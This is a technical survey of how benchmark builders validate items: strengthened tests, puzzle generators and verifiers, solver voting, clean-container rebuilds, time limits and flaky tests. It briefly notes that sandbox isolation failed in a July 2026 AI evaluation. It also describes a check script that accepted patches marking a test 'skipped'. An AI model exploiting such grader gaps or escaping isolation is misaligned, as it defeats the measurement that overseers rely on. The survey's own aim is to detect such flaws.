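Strengthening the tests can make this problem worse. Wu and colleagues note that if a submission must pass every test, adding tests can only reduce the number of submissions that pass. The new tests remove some false acceptances but may create false rejections, and checking them against planted bugs measures only the drop in false acceptances. Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests for all 500 items and found that, for 53 items, the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. After they corrected these, the tests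 still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

The model-written tests in Lu and colleagues' study show the same imbalance. On average, GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its tests for tasks from one source, DeepSWE, would rank best if judged only by the share of wrong patches they rejected (96.82%), but they accepted only 34.26% of the correct ones.

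Some builders try to get positive controls with little effort by rewriting the reference without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues keep a new test for SWE-bench Verified only if it still passes after such rewrites, and Yu and colleagues relax tests that reject mutants equivalent to the reference. This catches tests that depend on the code's internal structure. But these rewrites also preserve any arbitrary choices in the reference's behaviour. Every such rewrite of the word-counting function still returns "plum, apple", so the check doesn't reveal that a rule for ties is missing.

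Builders who want to expose that fault by running code need a correct answer that behaves differently from the reference wherever the instruction leaves a choice. Someone has to solve the problem again to produce one, preferably without having seen the reference, whereas a random edit to the reference is usually enough to produce a wrong program. The builders also need a reason to call the new answer correct other than that it passes the tests they are checking. Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so a good patch that those tests wrongly reject is labelled wrong. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in InteractBench because an official judge had already graded submissions by many different people.

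Tasks mined from code repositories seldom come with this kind of independent judge, so AI auditors have to write alternative fixes or engineers have to re-implement the task blind. If the tests reject one of these answers, someone then has to decide from the task's instruction whether it should have passed.

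## How are puzzle generators and their answer checkers validated?

A puzzle generator computes the answer to each puzzle it builds, so nobody has to infer what a developer intended, as they must with mined tasks. But the generator and the answer checker can both contain bugs, and a bug in either can affect thousands of items.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, call such a pair of programs a task family and write it as

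T = (G, V).

For each item, the generator G produces a text for the solver and a hidden state, which is a structured, machine-readable record of the same puzzle. For a puzzle about sages and fools, the text would be the islanders' remarks in English, and the hidden state would be a table of who said what about whom. The verifier V, also called a validator, computes the answer from the hidden state and compares the solver's submission with it. The puzzle family is sound only if the text, the hidden state and the computation all describe the same puzzle.

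### How far one bug spreads

SynLogic, a collection of logic-puzzle generators, includes futoshiki, in which the solver fills a grid with numbers, guided by signs that show which of two neighbouring cells holds the larger number. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, found that the futoshiki generator fills in the grid first and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. With the default four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so about 94% of stored solutions contradict their puzzles.

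Other bugs affect only some of a family's items. One Reasoning Gym generator writes questions about the number of business days between two dates. It prints the wrong year for the end date only when the interval runs into the next year.

Because faults come in clusters, the quality of a generated benchmark is hard to predict. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each with a 5% chance of being faulty. If people wrote the items separately, about 50 would be faulty, give or take 7. If the items came from ten families of 100, and each family had a 5% chance of a bug that ruined all its items, the average would still be 50, but there would be a 60% chance of no faulty items and a 40% chance of at least 100.

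Clustering also weakens the evidence from an audit. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that turns competition mathematics problems into new variants. Experts checked 209 variants from 149 families and found no errors. If the variants were independent, this would put the error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But variants in the same family share an answer program, and counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

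Fixing one bug can also correct a whole family of puzzles, provided the builders can tell which items it affected. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, stores the random seed and settings with every item, which makes affected items easier to trace and regenerate.

### Bugs in hand-written generators

Reasoning Gym uses handwritten generators and verifiers. Stojanovski and colleagues required every task to allow automatic grading. Besides difficulty, many generators let users vary a problem's structure or superficial details such as variable names. The generators are public, so developers can also train models on them.

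Automatic checkers can grade answers incorrectly. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler had language models read each generator's code, scoring rules, stored answers and sample prompts. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt sampled items at the easiest settings, where mistakes are easiest to recognise. A stronger model and then a person reviewed every answer that did not get full marks. The researchers reproduced each confirmed fault by hand. They found serious defects in the default behaviour of 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators (12%) and in nine of SynLogic's.

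| Reasoning Gym task | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this Game of Life pattern halt? | The scorer converts answers to truth values, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, even "False" | Every non-empty answer passes |
| Find the capturing move in Go | The generator adds a random stone after choosing the move and doesn't check that the move still captures | The stored answer can be wrong |
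| Count the rectangles in a drawing | The stored answer is the number drawn, but overlapping rectangles can form more | A correct count can fail |
| Calculate a power | The prompt shows (−2)² as −2² | The usual reading gives −4, but the stored answer is 4 |

In another case, the reference answer passes the check even though it doesn't solve the problem. The task is to integrate a function, and the verifier differentiates the submitted answer and compares the result with the original function. A bug sometimes stops the algebra software from solving the integral, so the generator stores the unsolved integral as the reference answer. This passes because differentiating the unsolved integral gives back the original function by definition.

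The model's attempts can reveal wrong stored answers and false rejections, because sensible answers then lose marks, but they can't reveal a verifier that accepts everything, as in the Game of Life task. Finding that fault requires reading the code or running a negative control. Sileo and colleagues include such a control in their own library, an automatic test that a verifier doesn't accept answers taken from unrelated items. They say that such tests check only the basic connection between generator and scorer, not whether the answers are right.

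The count of 13 excludes six generators that store one answer without establishing that it is the only valid one, and whose scorers reject any other. If their puzzles have other valid answers, these generators are also invalid under the condition S = P, and the total could reach 19 of 105 (18%). Sileo and colleagues don't use the audit to rank the collections, because it was neither independent nor blinded and they had corrected their own library throughout its development before examining the others.

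Reviewing code consistently is harder when a model has written a separate verifier for every item. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that judging the source was slow and largely subjective, partly because the verifiers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise. The researchers therefore audited the verifiers' decisions instead. An author with graduate training judged 177 answers from real models, of which the verifiers had accepted 101 and rejected 76, and disagreed with two decisions in each group. The verifiers' decisions thus matched the author's judgement 97.7% of the time. This figure applies to answers like those in the sample, and a different kind of answer from a later model could still expose a fault.

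### Families written by agents

In Liu and colleagues' SSLogic system, agents write both the puzzle generator and the answer checker. The system began with 400 puzzle families written by people and produced 953 after two rounds, with 21,389 items in all. The items are for training models, but a benchmark could use the same checks.

An agent starts from an existing puzzle family and writes a new generator and verifier with different rules. It runs both programs and fixes any crashes, a step called smoke testing. A simple program then checks the format, and another agent reviews the text for clarity, completeness and difficulty.

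SSLogic then takes a majority vote over the answers of three solvers, because any one solver may have a bug. These are the original solver and two that agents write separately. Each computes an answer from the hidden state, and the majority answer, y*, becomes the reference. If there is no majority, the family goes back for repair.

Finally, five reviewing agents solve the puzzle from its text alone. They can write and run Python but can't see the hidden state. If âᵢ is the answer from reviewer i, the puzzle passes when

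(1/n) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ ≡ y*] ≥ τ.

The term in brackets is 1 if the reviewer's answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. With n = 5 and τ = 3/5, at least three reviewers' answers must match the reference.

All three solvers read the hidden state, so their vote only compares code with code. They can agree perfectly even if the text gives a different rule from the code. The blind reviewers work from the text, so their answers test whether it describes the puzzle that the code solves. Rerunning a reference solution does not test this.

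In a sample of 100 runs, the solvers reached a consensus in 93, but only 55 families were accepted. Blind-review results exist for 70 of the families. All five reviewers matched the reference answer in 32 of these, and three or four did in another 23. The other 15 failed, including 11 in which no reviewer matched it. Reviewers may disagree because the text is ambiguous or only because the puzzle is hard. A stricter threshold would remove more ambiguous families, but also some of the hardest ones.

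Each accepted family cost $1.18 on average, including rejected attempts, and 88% of the budget went to the agents that did the checks.

### When every solver is wrong

Liu and colleagues then had people audit 100 randomly chosen families written with OpenAI's o4-mini. The auditors saw the generator, all three solvers, the text template and a sample item with its answer. They judged 85 families usable, seven of them with minor issues. With a sample this size, the true share of usable families could plausibly be from 77% to 91%.

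| Fault in the other 15 families | Number | Did the three solvers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The solvers used different logic | 5 | No |
| The code contradicted the text | 5 | Yes |
| All the solvers used the same flawed algorithm | 3 | Yes |
| The text left out necessary information | 2 | Not stated |

The vote flagged the five families where the solvers disagreed. In eight other families, all three solvers agreed on a wrong answer. In one of those eight, the text described swaps that worked in both directions, but the code allowed them in only one direction. Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches tend to occur when an agent rewrites the description of a well-known problem but keeps its algorithm.

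Blind review should catch such mismatches, but it evidently missed some. The two versions of a rule often give the same answer, so possibly a few sampled items were not enough to distinguish them. Reviewers may also recognise the well-known problem and solve that instead of the one stated, just as the author did.

A calculation shows why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three solvers each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are wrong is

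3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

This is the worst case because it assumes that the solvers who are wrong all give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, there is no majority and the family goes back for repair.

Now suppose that in 5% of families all the solvers share a misreading. They are then all wrong in those families, and the earlier calculation applies to the other 95%. The chance of a wrong majority is

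0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%.

| Number of solvers | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority with a shared misreading in 5% of families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

Adding solvers almost eliminates the independent errors but cannot bring the total below 5%.

The errors in SSLogic were far from independent. If each solver had independently been wrong 10% of the time, all three would have been wrong in about one family in a thousand, but the auditors found that they were all wrong in eight in a hundred. Independent errors would produce that rate only if each solver were wrong about 43% of the time.

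### Voting on test outputs

Voting can also supply the expected outputs for programming problems that have no reference solution. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make contest-style training problems. Language models write a problem, test inputs and several candidate solutions. The researchers run every candidate on each input and take the most common output as correct.

They then choose the candidate that does best on half of the tests and confirm the choice on the other half, which guards against choosing one that did well by luck. But the expected outputs in both halves come from the same vote, so checking against the second half cannot reveal a mistake that most of the candidates share.

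They measured the vote's accuracy on 500 existing contest problems with known outputs. With four solutions from the model DeepSeek-R1-0528, the vote gave the correct output 94.4% of the time. Using sixteen solutions raised this only to 95.1%. If the solutions' errors were independent, a vote among sixteen would almost never be wrong, so most of the remaining errors must be shared.

Mixing model families helped more. In another test, four solutions from DeepSeek's model gave 89.9% accuracy, while two from that model and two from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gave 92.6%. Using four from each raised accuracy only to 92.9%. The comparison doesn't include four Qwen solutions alone, so part of the gain may have come from Qwen being the better solver.

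People also audited 150 of the newly written problems. They judged 90.0% of the problems well defined, but the voted outputs were wrong in 12.7%. Nearly all of the wrong outputs (94%) were empty because the problem asked for a function without specifying what the program should read or print. A program that only defines a function prints nothing, so even correct candidates would agree on an empty output.

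The pattern was so regular that a simple filter could reject every test set that showed it, and the researchers added one before building the final training set. If the filter removes 94% of the wrong outputs, the error rate should fall to somewhat under 1%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it comes from the same 150 problems that revealed the pattern. The auditors also had no official outputs to check against, so they may have missed some subtler mistakes. On the existing contest problems, which had official outputs, about 5% of individual voted outputs were wrong.

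### Using agreement more carefully

Agreement between solvers can be more useful as a warning about the benchmark than as proof of an answer, because the solvers could share a mistake. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite in which coding agents rebuild old software. The builders found 28 defects in its verifiers, including 24 false rejections and two false acceptances, and in all but one case they had at first blamed the model. They recommend investigating the benchmark whenever several separately generated programs agree with one another but not with the stored answer.

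*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic puzzles, has a more thorough check for shared misreadings. After its builders finish a puzzle's text, two agents based on models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately translate it into formal constraints, and logic software derives the answers. Because both translations may contain the same misreading even when their answers match, the builders also compare each translation with the text.

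To find a missing rule, they look for situations that the constraints allow but the text forbids. To find an unjustified rule, they temporarily remove one constraint and examine the situations this newly allows. If the text permits any of them, the constraint was unjustified. A human logic expert reviews these cases, as well as answers on which the two agents agree.

### Generators that are too narrow

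A family of items can misrepresent the task it is meant to cover even if every answer is correct. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) addresses this problem in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The original puzzles usually have three to five pairs each, but ARC-GEN has a generator for each of the 400 training puzzles and can produce as many pairs as users need.

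In one puzzle, three pink rectangles lie on a cyan background, and some have holes. The rule is to draw a green border around each rectangle and fill the holes with yellow. A generator that never made holes would be easier to write, and all its input-output pairs would follow the rule, but a program that only drew borders would pass every test.

To guard against this, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each generator reproduce every original pair for its puzzle exactly. A generator that couldn't draw holes would fail this check. But the check supplies the positions and sizes directly instead of running the code that normally picks them at random, so it doesn't show that random sampling will ever produce grids like the originals.

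Moffitt also ran the solution programs from two existing projects, BARC and RE-ARC, on the new pairs, and both sets solved all of them. BARC's programs solved only 3.7% of RE-ARC's pairs, whose generators deliberately vary features that the original puzzles keep fixed. A perfect result is good evidence that the generated pairs follow the right rules. It is no evidence of breadth, since correct programs would also solve every pair from a generator that never made holes, so the reproduction check is still necessary.

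Breadth mattered because Moffitt intended the generators for a 2025 Google contest to write the shortest program for each puzzle. Contestants could have stored the outputs of the few original pairs in their code, so the organisers tested submissions on 100,000 generated pairs. If a generator never made holes, a program that ignored them could have won by being shorter.

### Structural gates and a second engine

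A generator can also produce correctly graded items that don't involve the skill they are meant to test. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) checks each item for this problem before accepting it. The benchmark covers defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can defeat a conclusion and a further argument can restore it.

Each candidate item must pass structural gates, which are rules specific to its task type. In one type, the model must label each of several claims as justified, overruled or undecided. The gates require all three statuses to occur and limit how often any one does, so that a model gains little by always giving the most common answer. Symbolic software called PyArg then computes which claims stand, and the generator rejects the candidate if the result doesn't show the kind of reasoning the task requires. For tasks where the model must change the outcome of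 an argument, the builders also exclude items if the generator hasn't established which sufficient change is smallest among the options it examines.

The builders reran all 1,440 items in the finished benchmark from their stored form, and every reference answer passed. They note that this shows only internal consistency, because the rerun used PyArg again.

Arg2P, a separate implementation of the same formal theory, provided an independent check. Its results matched the stored status of every claim across 11,400 evaluations. This is stronger evidence than agreement among programs written by one model, because other developers built Arg2P and a published theory defines the right answer. But both engines start from the formal version of each argument, so their agreement is no evidence that the English descriptions, which the model has to formalise in one type of task, are accurate.

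The comparison revealed one difference in how the engines grade answers. PyArg treats two rules with the same content as a single rule, while Arg2P keeps them separate. Deveci and colleagues screened 17,640 model answers and regraded the 625 that this difference might affect. Three changed from fail to pass, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

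## What do a clean sandbox and a runtime budget add?

The same code can pass a test on one computer and fail it on another because of a missing library, a newer compiler, a blocked network connection or a shortage of memory. Every check that runs code therefore shows only that an item works where its builders ran it. A clean sandbox controls what is installed on the machine, and a runtime budget controls how much time, memory and processing power the code gets.

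### Building from nothing

Most software items come with a container image. A thorough check of one has five steps.

1. Pin the dependencies, which means recording the exact version of everything the item uses. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, present PerfRace, a benchmark in which agents make real software run faster. They pin each project's revision, the base image, the language tools, the libraries, the input data and the expected outputs.
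2. Build. A script starts from the base image, installs the dependencies and compiles the code.
3. Run the verifier on the starting code, which should fail, and on the reference solution, which should pass.
4. Discard the container and everything that the build and the tests left in it.
5. Rebuild in a new container from the script alone, and run the verifier again. The results should not change.

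The last two steps catch faults that an ordinary run can't. Suppose an agent installs a missing library by hand to get a project to build, but never adds it to the script. Every later run in that container passes because the library is still there. But anyone who builds the item from the script gets an error, and every model fails the item whatever it submits.

A build without errors shows that the syntax is valid, that the compiler found the names the code refers to and, in languages that check types, that the types fit together. In Python it shows much less, since a misspelt function name causes no error until that line runs. A build never shows that the program does what the instruction asks.

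A C program can compile without a definite meaning, because the language standard leaves some operations undefined and lets the compiler handle them in any way. For example, a program might check whether x + 1 is greater than x, where x is the largest integer the type can hold. Without optimisation, the sum usually wraps round to a negative number and the program returns "false". An optimising compiler may assume that the sum never overflows, so the program returns "true". If the stored answer came from one build, a correct submission could fail under the other.

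This is a particular risk for generated programs. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) describe a generator that grows programs by repeatedly applying rewriting rules. They ran its C programs through several tools that detect undefined behaviour. They also generated the same programs in different languages and confirmed that all versions logged the same sequence of operations. They call the result strong evidence, but not proof, that the programs are sound.

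### How much a fresh container catches

Bouzenia and Pradel's October 2026 paper on BenchMeUp, the system that builds benchmarks from plain-language specifications, gives unusually detailed figures on clean rebuilds. They asked BenchMeUp for 200 items, 50 for each of four tasks: repairing a bug, writing a test that reproduces a reported issue, finding compiler settings that make a C program faster, and fixing a warning from the code-analysis tool SonarQube.

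The construction agents work in stages, such as setting up the project, building both versions and writing the test scripts. After each stage, BenchMeUp copies the agent's files into a fresh container and runs the setup and checks there, regardless of what the agent reported. It also repeats the checks from earlier stages in case a later change broke something. If a check fails, the agent sees the result and can try again, up to a set number of attempts.

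The agents finished 198 items. In 108 of them (55%), at least one stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one. Of the 170 such failures, 82 happened because the build relied on something left over in the agent's container, and 47 because the test scripts didn't work in the new environment. The agents corrected all of these failures before BenchMeUp accepted the items. They might have noticed some of the faults later without the fresh container, so the share of items that would have stayed broken is probably below 55%.

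Of the 198 finished items, 196 passed a final run of the packaged commands, and existing tools for the four tasks could use 189 of those. Bouzenia and Pradel also checked all 198 against seven criteria, and 180 (91%) met every one. They applied the same criteria to 200 items from Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which had the same specifications but no outside system to replay its work.

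| Items remaining after each criterion | BenchMeUp | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 198 | 200 |
| Comes from a real source | 197 | 194 |
| Fits the specification | 188 | 161 |
| Isn't a duplicate | 188 | 121 |
| Has all the required files | 188 | 91 |
| Builds | 188 | 30 |
| Its commands run | 186 | 14 |
| Its commands give the expected outcome | 180 | 10 |

Codex delivered 91 distinct, suitable items with all their files, but 61 of those (67%) didn't build. None of BenchMeUp's items failed at the build stage. Its 18 failures came either before the build, when an agent chose unsuitable material, or after it, when the commands broke or gave the wrong outcome.

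BenchMeUp cost less per valid item, at $0.87 against about $1.40 for Codex. Codex cost less per item overall, at $0.07 against $0.79, but only one in twenty of its items was valid, and someone would still have to find the ten valid ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because Codex ran on the small model that BenchMeUp used for construction, while BenchMeUp also used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to plan the work and search for material. That may explain part of the gap, especially in the choice of sources.

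Running a benchmark in a fresh container reproduces any mistakes in its grading. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand and found that six had a defective check script, the command that decides whether a submission is correct. For example, a script could accept a patch that marked the relevant test as "skipped", because no test then failed. With a sample of 40, the true share of defective scripts could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. Three of the 40 items were also invalid for other reasons. In two of them, the agent had written its own description of the issue instead of using the original, and in the third, the reference test exercised a function unrelated to the issue.

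Requiring a clean build also affects which items get into the benchmark. The construction agents gave up on 134 of the 332 candidates they tried, some because the material was unsuitable and others because the agents couldn't get them to work. When Claude Opus 5 did the construction for three of the four tasks, it built 40 candidates that the smaller model had dropped, so some of the dropped candidates were sound but hard to build. If such projects are also hard to work on, leaving them out makes the benchmark easier.

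### Environments that stop working

An item that passes a clean rebuild on the day of release can fail one a year later. Seven of BenchMeUp's 196 packaged items were unusable when Bouzenia and Pradel ran existing tools on them, in some cases because build files had since disappeared from the internet or the version of pip, Python's package installer, was no longer compatible. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, list this kind of drift among the ways agent benchmarks accumulate defects. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and found defects of some kind in 28 of its 89 tasks.

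Pinning a version number doesn't help if the server stops offering that version. Saving the finished image is safer because it already contains every file, though it doesn't protect a test that contacts an outside service when it runs.

Some companies can't keep old environments. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta makes benchmark tasks from requests that its developers typed into a coding assistant. All the code is in one huge repository. Its compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and its search services index only the latest code, so going back to last year's version is impractical. Instead, the pipeline removes the developer's change from today's code and asks the model to make the change again.

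This works only until later edits conflict with the removal. The task then drops out, so Meta has to keep replacing tasks. The tasks in use always run on current code, but scores from different months are hard to compare because they come from different tasks.

### Tests that need the network

Benchmark builders often block the network while a model works, mainly so that it can't look up the answer. If the block also applies during grading, it can cause false rejections.

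Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Arctic-SWE* while evaluating small coding models on SWE-bench Verified. They graded submissions without network access and excluded 17 of the 500 items.

| Reason for exclusion | Items |
|---|---|
| The reference's own test needs the network | 9 |
| The recorded test names don't match the test log | 3 |
| The image no longer finds the tests | 2 |
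| The reference patch fails its own tests | 2 |
| The tests pass before anyone changes the code | 1 |

The nine network tests post data to a public testing website or a text-sharing service, or check whether live web links work. To confirm that the missing network caused the timeouts, Liu and colleagues compared runs with the network on and off. Models had solved each of the nine items with it on, but every attempt timed out with it off. They kept one other item that timed out in both settings, reasoning that the task itself made the test slow, not the isolation.

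The other eight exclusions are due to faults in the benchmark itself, not the network. Human annotators had already screened the benchmark, but running the reference solution in the current image would expose most of these faults.

Excluding items makes scores slightly harder to compare with other people's. One of the Arctic-SWE models solved 62.0% of the remaining 483 items. Its score on all 500 would be between 59.9%, if it failed all 17 excluded items, and 63.3%, if it solved them all.

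Another solution is to block the network only while the model works. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues turn the network back on for the verifier because 32 of the 642 tasks download dependencies during testing. This keeps those tasks in the benchmark, but their grades depend on outside servers that may be down or change what they offer.

Isolation can also fail, as it did in an AI evaluation in July 2026.

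### Time, memory and processors

A time limit stops programs that would run forever. Limits on memory and processors keep one program from crashing others on the same machine or taking the resources they need. If any of these limits is too tight, the check can reject a correct answer.

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous settings it tested. That is more than the gap between neighbouring models at the top of many leaderboards.

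Part of the difficulty is that a container has separate settings for the amount of a resource it is guaranteed and the most it may use. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic's system set both to each task's stated requirement, so a container could never use more than its guaranteed amount. If a task states 2 gigabytes of memory, and the build usually needs 1.8 but briefly needs 2.3, the system kills the container at that moment, even if the rest of the machine is idle.

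Liu and colleagues reserve half a gibibyte of memory and a quarter of a processor for each sandbox, but let it use up to 16 gibibytes and four processors. They run as many as 252 sandboxes at once, which would take about 4,000 gibibytes if all reached the memory limit together. They rely on this not happening, and delay new sandboxes when memory or processor use gets too high. This avoids killing programs needlessly, but a program's speed may depend on how much the other sandboxes are using.

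Terminal-Bench recalibrated its limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then choosing reasonable settings that were still high enough not to affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Some of the improvement may have another cause, since version 4.0 also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy.

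Sometimes the verifier itself uses too much memory or time. In SWE-Bench Pro, the verifier for Go projects tested the whole repository, although only a few tests counted towards the grade. Some runs exhausted the memory or timed out. Dan and colleagues restricted 253 tasks to the packages that contain graded tests, which eliminated these failures without dropping any graded tests. For the same reason, they changed the run scripts of 231 tasks that had been running a full test suite.

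Too many processors can also cause failures. One Python tool, which speeds up testing by dividing the tests among several processes, chose the number of processes automatically. It started up to 128 for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Dan and colleagues capped the number at four.

### Setting a time limit

A correct program whose average running time is close to the time limit will sometimes exceed it by chance. Suppose the program takes 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds (15%), and the limit is 10 seconds. The limit is (10 − 8) / 1.2 = 1.67 standard deviations above the average. If the times follow a normal distribution, the program exceeds the limit 4.8% of the time, or about one run in 20. Real running times tend to have a longer tail on the slow side, so the true figure is probably higher.

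| Change to the example | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Reduce the variation to 10% | 0.6% |
| Raise the limit to 11 seconds | 0.6% |
| Use a machine that is 20% slower | 39% |

A somewhat slower machine distorts results far more than ordinary variation in runtime does, so a limit in seconds means little without a description of the hardware. Builders can reduce this problem by timing the reference solution on the same machine and setting the limit at several times that runtime.

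The right time limit depends on whether the task requires speed. In a programming contest, the limit is part of the task, so a program that exceeds it is wrong. Raising the limit could let a slow method pass, which would be a false acceptance. But if the instruction has no speed requirement, a slow program that gives the right result satisfies it, and a timeout is a false rejection.

The model's working time needs a limit too. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task and grade whatever patch exists at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline in 78 runs, and its patch passed in 65 of them. Counting every timeout as a failure would have rejected those 65 passing patches and lowered the model's score from 94.9% to about 84.8%.

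### When speed is the score

In PerfRace, an agent's score is the number of times faster the software runs after its changes, provided that the output is still correct. A noisy measurement therefore changes the score directly. Tan and colleagues test each task's timing before they accept it. They build a fresh image, run the unmodified project several times, discard the warm-up runs and calculate the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

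CV = s / x̄, where s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1).

For example, suppose five runs take 7.6, 8.3, 7.9, 8.4 and 7.8 seconds. The mean is 8.0 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 4.2%, which is below the required 10%. A full run of the verifier must also finish within 1,200 seconds. If a task's run times vary too much, the builders resize it, change the number of repetitions, or reject it. A human reviewer must also confirm that fresh builds give the same verdict on correctness.

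Of PerfRace's 100 tasks, 99 measure elapsed time. All 99 meet the limit, and 84 have a CV below 6%. The remaining task measures "gas", a fixed amount that the Ethereum blockchain assigns to each operation in a transaction. The total was exactly 874,508 in each of three fresh containers. Counting operations removes the noise completely, but for most software the count is only a rough guide to how long a user waits.

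A low CV shows that runs close together agree, but not that the machine will be equally fast an hour later. One agent trying to speed up a C compiler made a change that appeared to cut the running time by 9.4%. The agent had timed the old and new versions in separate batches. When it alternated between the two versions, their median times were nearly identical, so the apparent improvement had come from a difference between the batches.

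PerfRace keeps the best correct result from all of an agent's submissions, so noise can look like progress. If each score had random noise of 6%, an agent that submitted unchanged code ten times would show an apparent speed-up of about 9%. Averaging four runs for each score would halve the noise and roughly halve this bias.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Its result may depend on the order in which two processes finish, the time of day or the speed of a connection. A single successful run of the reference solution is weak evidence that a test isn't flaky.

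If a test fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test fails 2% of the time, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 149 runs, because 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05 only when n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3. If each run takes two minutes, checking one item takes about five hours.

| How often the test fails | Chance that 3 runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
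|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 2% | 6% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 598 |

A few repeated runs will therefore find the tests that fail often and miss most of those that fail rarely. More runs may not help if they aren't independent. For example, a test that fails only at the end of a month will pass all 149 runs if they are done in one afternoon mid-month.

Mild flakiness adds up when an item has many tests. If a correct submission must pass ten tests that each fail 2% of the time, it passes all ten 82% of the time. With 50 such tests, it passes all of them 36% of the time. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks in which the list of required tests named a whole file, so any flaky test in the file could fail a correct patch.

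Flakiness can also cause false acceptances. If an unrelated test happens to fail on the old code, the builders may mistake it for a fail-to-pass test. It will then usually pass no matter what the model does. The median task in Meta's benchmark has just one fail-to-pass test, so if that test was misidentified, an empty patch will usually pass the task.

Jha and colleagues found such mistakes when they ran each test only once on the old code. Tests failed because of infrastructure errors, timeouts or a lack of memory. Their pipeline, REAP, now runs each test three times. The first two runs are warm-ups, because early runs often fail while the sandbox is still starting. A test counts as fail-to-pass only if the third run fails and its log doesn't match a known pattern of temporary failure.

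The warm-ups deal with start-up problems, but not with tests that fail at random. A test that fails 2% of the time has a 2% chance of failing on the third run. Requiring all three runs to fail would reduce that chance to less than one in 100,000, with no extra runs, and would not exclude any test that reliably fails on the old code. REAP also doesn't repeat the tests on the code with the developer's change. It accepts tests that last passed on the current code and that nobody has flagged as flaky, so an unnoticed flaky test can still make a correct answer fail.

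Another step in REAP probably matters more. Before any tests run, a language model removes those unrelated to the change. If a task has 20 unrelated tests that each fail 2% of the time, there is a 33% chance that at least one fails on the run that counts. Removing them beforehand eliminates most of that risk and makes the repeated runs practical. The model agreed with the joint judgement of Jha and colleagues on 86% of the 50 test-change pairs they checked. The pipeline produced 132 tasks when they filtered first, compared with 108 when they ran the tests first.

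Builders can also repeat the grading of each patch instead of repeating the check on the item. Dan and colleagues grade each patch once in the sandbox where the model worked and again in a fresh container. If the two grades differ, they grade the patch twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three fresh results. If a correct patch fails 2% of the time at random, this rule reduces false rejections to about 0.12%. Most patches need no extra runs, so the rule takes far less compute than running every test 149 times.

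Grading in a fresh container also prevents failures caused by files the model left behind. In a separate experiment, Dan and colleagues graded patches only in the container where the model had worked. Two of the programs through which the models worked used a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a component with the program's version of Node, and the grader crashed when it tried to load that component, so the runs counted as failures.

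## Which outputs are removed or quarantined, and how does that change the benchmark?

A benchmark item can build cleanly, run within its limits and give the same result every time, yet fail to measure a model's ability. This happens when the verifier passes before the model has done anything, so every model gets the point, or when the task is impossible, so none does. Builders try to remove these degenerate items before release, but their removal rules also change how hard the benchmark is and what it covers.

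### Six kinds of degenerate output

| Kind | Effect on scores | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved at the start | Every model gets the point | Run the verifier on the untouched starting state, where it should fail |
| Unsolvable | No model gets the point | Run a reference solution, and confirm that everything the task mentions exists |
| Duplicated | One problem counts several times | Compare the texts, the answers and, for puzzles, the hidden states |
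| Ambiguous | Reasonable readings lose points | Have several solvers work from the text alone and compare their answers |
| Non-deterministic | The same answer gets different grades | Build the item twice from nothing and compare the results |
| Empty expected result | A program that does nothing passes | Search the stored answers for empty values, and submit an empty answer |

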